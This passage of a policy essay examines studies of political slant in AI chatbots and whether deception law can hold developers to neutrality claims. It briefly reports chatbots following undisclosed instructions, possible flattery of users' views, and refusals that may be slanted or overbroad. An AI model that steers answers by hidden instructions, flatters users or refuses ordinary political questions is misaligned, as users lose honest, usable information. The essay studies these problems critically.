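A reader may see an accurate answer as partisan, so perceived slant is not always a fault. But most of the topics concerned values more than facts, and people in both parties saw the same slant, so mistaken perceptions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

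In June 2026 The Washington Post put the study's questions to six newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% (The Decoder, *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40%, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27% (Mediaite, *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*). Even Arya, which the social network Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

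The Post limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that its customers do not normally use Claude this way, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The word limit cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini gave both sides within it. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. On those topics, a model that followed the evidence would count as slanted.

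### How far the results depend on the test

OpenAI's models did much better in a study of Swedish politics. Researchers asked six models to perform 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues and analysed about 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the texts favoured no single party and that GPT stood out as mostly neutral and balanced. Grok differed markedly from the others on migration, crime and gender. The Post and the Swedish researchers used different questions, countries and answer lengths, so both results can be right.

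The research studio Convovo found a much larger partisan gap in October 2026 when it made models choose a candidate. It asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, told them to name one candidate without hedging, and repeated each question three times. Among answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

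The models behaved very differently under other conditions. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo made both changes at once, so the cause is unclear. The ChatGPT and Grok apps also refused the original question, which Convovo had asked through the companies' developer interfaces.

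*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists paraphrasing, answer format, the order of the options and the user's identity among the factors that can move a model's measured political position. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models a political questionnaire in 300 configurations and 14 languages. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly affected each model's position. An official who ran the questionnaire only once could not know how much of the result came from the model rather than the setup.

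Princeton researchers came closest to testing what consumers see. Just before the 2026 midterms, they had 160 people ask election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of earlier conversations on and off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Memory also widened the gap between answers by roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The effects are small and the analysis is preliminary, but a Republican and a Democrat may receive slightly different versions of the same product.

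The evidence that models lean left is stronger than the evidence of how far they lean. Several methods show a left lean in American tests, and when the Post repeated each question five times, the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with how real parties voted, which provides a firmer reference point. The comparison places a model among the parties but does not establish which party is right.

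### Which results could support a deception case

A test is useful in court only if it measures what the company promised.

| What the company claims | Useful evidence | Evidence that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "It helps supporters of both parties equally" | Paired requests put to the consumer product | A survey of perceived slant |
| "It answers election questions accurately" | Answers checked against official records | A high even-handedness score |
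| "It never tells you how to vote" | Voting questions asked in ordinary accounts | Answers from the interface for software developers |
| "Users in both parties find it fair" | A representative survey of those users | Scores from an AI grader |
| "We have not steered its political answers" | System prompts, training records and instructions to raters | Any test of answers alone |

The difference between answers in the app and answers through the developers' interface could decide a case. An official suing over what consumers received should use the Princeton audit of the app, in which ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Convovo's results, which came from the developers' interface, look damaging to a company that says its chatbot stays out of elections, but they don't show what consumers received.

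Accuracy is easier to litigate than neutrality. In a study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An official could compare that figure with a specific claim about accuracy. The study's headline result was that 90% of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but this is much less useful because it combines mistakes with disputed judgements.

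The Stanford survey could even help a developer, because a slant is harder to call hidden if Democrats and Republicans can both see it. An official could reply that the participants compared answers side by side, while an ordinary user sees only one.

A company's internal tests may be the best evidence of whether its claims about bias are true, because they use its own definition of bias and show what it knew. If OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT never takes one side, it would struggle to explain its test scores for one-sided coverage. The same records would support a narrower claim that it had reduced bias by 30% on its published test.

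### What developers have promised

Anthropic's published commitments are fairly specific. It wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms where possible and make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and it publishes the system prompt that contains these instructions. But it also says that businesses building on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, so an official could not assume that the same commitments apply to every product using the model.

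OpenAI has described feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. In a later post, in October 2025, it wrote that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". That is an aim, but OpenAI's spokesperson went further, telling the Post that the company had built ChatGPT "to be objective by default". A customer could reasonably take that as a description of the product.

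OpenAI's main public statement of its aims is its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising the document around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and caring about those affected. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance.

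An official would struggle to treat the Spec as a guarantee about any particular answer. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the update, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). But the company also says it trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets, which is a factual claim about its own conduct. If OpenAI published these aims while secretly training ChatGPT to favour a party, the Spec would be strong evidence that it had misled people.

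The Spec's promise of objectivity is also in tension with a new passage on how memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. Someone who has told ChatGPT about her conservative views may want answers that take them into account, but objectivity suggests that she should get the same description of an election as her liberal neighbour. The Princeton audit began only two days after the update, so it cannot show what effect the passage had.

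### The government as a buyer

The federal government has also demanded neutrality as a buyer of language models. Under Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, agencies may buy only models that give truthful answers and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

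These two requirements can conflict when the evidence favours one party's position. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's effort does not yet explain how to define or measure ideological bias. The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 implementing guidance relies largely on documentation. Agencies are to obtain acceptable-use policies, summaries of how the model works, materials for users and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can therefore ask how a vendor pursues neutrality without deciding what a neutral ranking of presidents would be.

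The government has more freedom when it buys chatbots than when it regulates them. If the Department of Agriculture dislikes a chatbot's politics, it can choose another for its staff, and the public can still use the rejected one. A company that sues over a lost contract also has a weaker free speech argument than one facing a penalty for what it tells private customers. That freedom has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), a case about grants, the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme it is paying for.

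The difference between the government buying a model and regulating one is smaller if the developer uses the same model for everybody. A company that retrains its model to win a federal contract may change the answers millions of private users receive, even though no official has ordered that change. It could avoid this by giving the government a separate system prompt or a separately tuned version.

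### The case for legal pressure

Officials have a serious reason to care about hidden slant, because conversations with chatbots can change political preferences. Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with three language models. Nobody instructed the models to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

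Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Because these chatbots were instructed to persuade, the results show what a developer could do with a secret instruction, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a mild, unintended slant in an answer about tariffs.

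Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. The usual remedy in deception law is disclosure, but even if an official lawfully and correctly made a developer disclose a slant, the chatbot might still influence people who read the notice.

The public also cannot count on companies to correct a slant unprompted. Westwood and his colleagues showed in 2025 that simply instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted. A year later, most of the models in the Post's test still gave many one-sided answers, and Hall told the newspaper he had expected the other models to catch up with Gemini. He also said people preferred neutral answers to answers matching their own party, which should give companies a commercial reason to improve. But Fisher and colleagues cite other research in which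 people preferred models that reinforced their views, so companies may instead have a commercial reason to flatter their customers.

Some developers acted before the Missouri letters. Anthropic has trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and has reported assessments of political bias since February 2025. The case for legal pressure is therefore strongest where a company claims to be neutral and cannot produce any tests. An official can ask for those tests without preferring any answer.

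### Correction towards whoever holds office

Suppose a chatbot makes ten slanted statements about politicians, five against each party. A Republican official complains about the five against Republicans, and the developer corrects them. Each correction may be justified, but the five slanted statements that remain are all against Democrats, so the chatbot is more accurate but less balanced. A Democratic successor could then press the developer to shift it in the other direction.

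The FTC's one-sided examples make this risk more credible. The New Republic notes that the agency's proposal mentions xAI only in a footnote about how companies advertise accuracy, even though Grok has at times followed undisclosed instructions or searched for Musk's views.

There is little evidence so far that official pressure has moved chatbots to the right. Brookings tested seven of them with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed notably in response to shifting politics in Washington. Grok's change is a poor example of a company giving in to officials, since Musk has openly wanted it to reflect a different outlook. The Post's results, from almost a year after the procurement order, also show no general shift towards conservative answers.

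Broad tests could miss a narrow correction, however. If a developer changed only its chatbot's answers about Trump and antisemitism, questions about taxes and the electoral college would not reveal the change. To detect it, a researcher would need to have asked the same question many times in the consumer app, both before and after the official's complaint.

The most visible response to political pressure has been publicity. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic highlighted its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The timing suggests a motive for the publicity, but it does not show that Anthropic made Claude more conservative.

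### Refusal as the safest answer

A company can rarely mislead customers by openly declining to answer, so deception law gives a cautious developer a reason to make its chatbot refuse. A narrow refusal may do little harm. If ChatGPT declines to recommend a candidate, for example, it can still tell people what the candidates propose, and they can choose without its recommendation.

A broad filter would do more harm. If it blocked every question containing a politician's name, a user could not ask how her senator voted on a drug-price bill. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusals could also keep members of a minority group from learning their rights.

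Refusals can also be slanted. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models handle legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries. Two Qwen models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the pairs. The other models tested did so in at most 2.8%. Similarly, a chatbot that declined to criticise the current president but readily criticised his predecessor would be taking a side.

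Blanket refusal of political questions is still mostly a prediction. In Anthropic's test, refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4, and OpenAI found political refusals rare in its own models. OpenAI also counts unjustified refusals as bias, which gives its engineers a reason not to handle every political problem by refusing. The apps do refuse to recommend candidates, but no public evidence connects those refusals to an attorney general's demand.

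### One answer, two attorneys general

Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as "politically balanced", and a user asks it to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. The chatbot declines and instead gives one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. For Trump, it mentions his condemnation of neo-Nazis after Charlottesville and his dinner with Nick Fuentes. For Biden, it mentions his national strategy against antisemitism and complaints that he responded too slowly to campus protests.

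A Republican attorney general writes that mentioning the dinner is a smear, since the chatbot mentions nothing comparable about any Democrat, and he wants the company to remove it. A Democratic attorney general writes that giving every president one good and one bad fact creates a false balance between very different records. She wants the chatbot to say which record is worse. Both quote the word "balanced" and threaten to sue under their states' UDAP laws.

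As they see it, the Republican is asking for equal treatment and the Democrat is asking for agreement with the evidence. Removing the dinner from the answer would strengthen the Democrat's complaint, while an answer that ranks Trump last would invite the complaint that Missouri made in 2025. Refusing to discuss the subject would probably end both disputes, but it would leave the user without an answer.

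The developer could instead give different answers in the two states, since chatbots can often see a user's approximate location, as the Princeton researchers note. But a user who crossed the state line would then get a different account of the same presidents. If the developer did not disclose this, it would be steering its answers for a reason users had not chosen, which the FTC says may be deceptive.

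Both officials dislike the answer, but neither has a good deception case, because neither has shown that reasonable users understood "balanced" in the way the official prefers. If the developer had published its rule of one favourable and one unfavourable fact per president, an official could check the answer against it and find that the developer had kept its promise.

No two attorneys general appear to have made opposite demands about the same chatbot answer yet, but chatbots have already been criticised for giving balanced answers. In March 2026, MRC Free Speech America (2026) attacked Claude's "absurd fence-sitting response" to a question about a dispute involving Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, and criticised ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for also presenting both sides.

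### Vaguer promises

Deception law can discourage companies from making specific claims. A developer that claims to score 95% on a published test of equal treatment gives officials something to disprove, whereas a rival that calls its chatbot a "thinking partner" does not. If officials pursue the first company and ignore the second, lawyers will advise both to use the vaguer language, and customers will know less about what they are buying. The first company may also test less often, since each unfavourable result could be used as evidence against it.

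So far developers have mostly become more specific about what they mean by neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed definitions and scores in the four months after Missouri's letters and the procurement order. The order may have encouraged this, because a company that wants government customers needs a way to show that its models are neutral.

OpenAI says it cut detailed guidance from its Model Spec because more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions do not cover. Most of the cuts concerned style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, though he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. None of this suggests that fear of liability drove the revision.

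Officials could weaken the incentive to be vague by giving companies credit for honest testing. Missouri already waives civil penalties for careful companies that make genuine errors. An attorney general could announce the same treatment for developers that publish their definition of neutrality, test the consumer product regularly, and report bad results as well as good ones.
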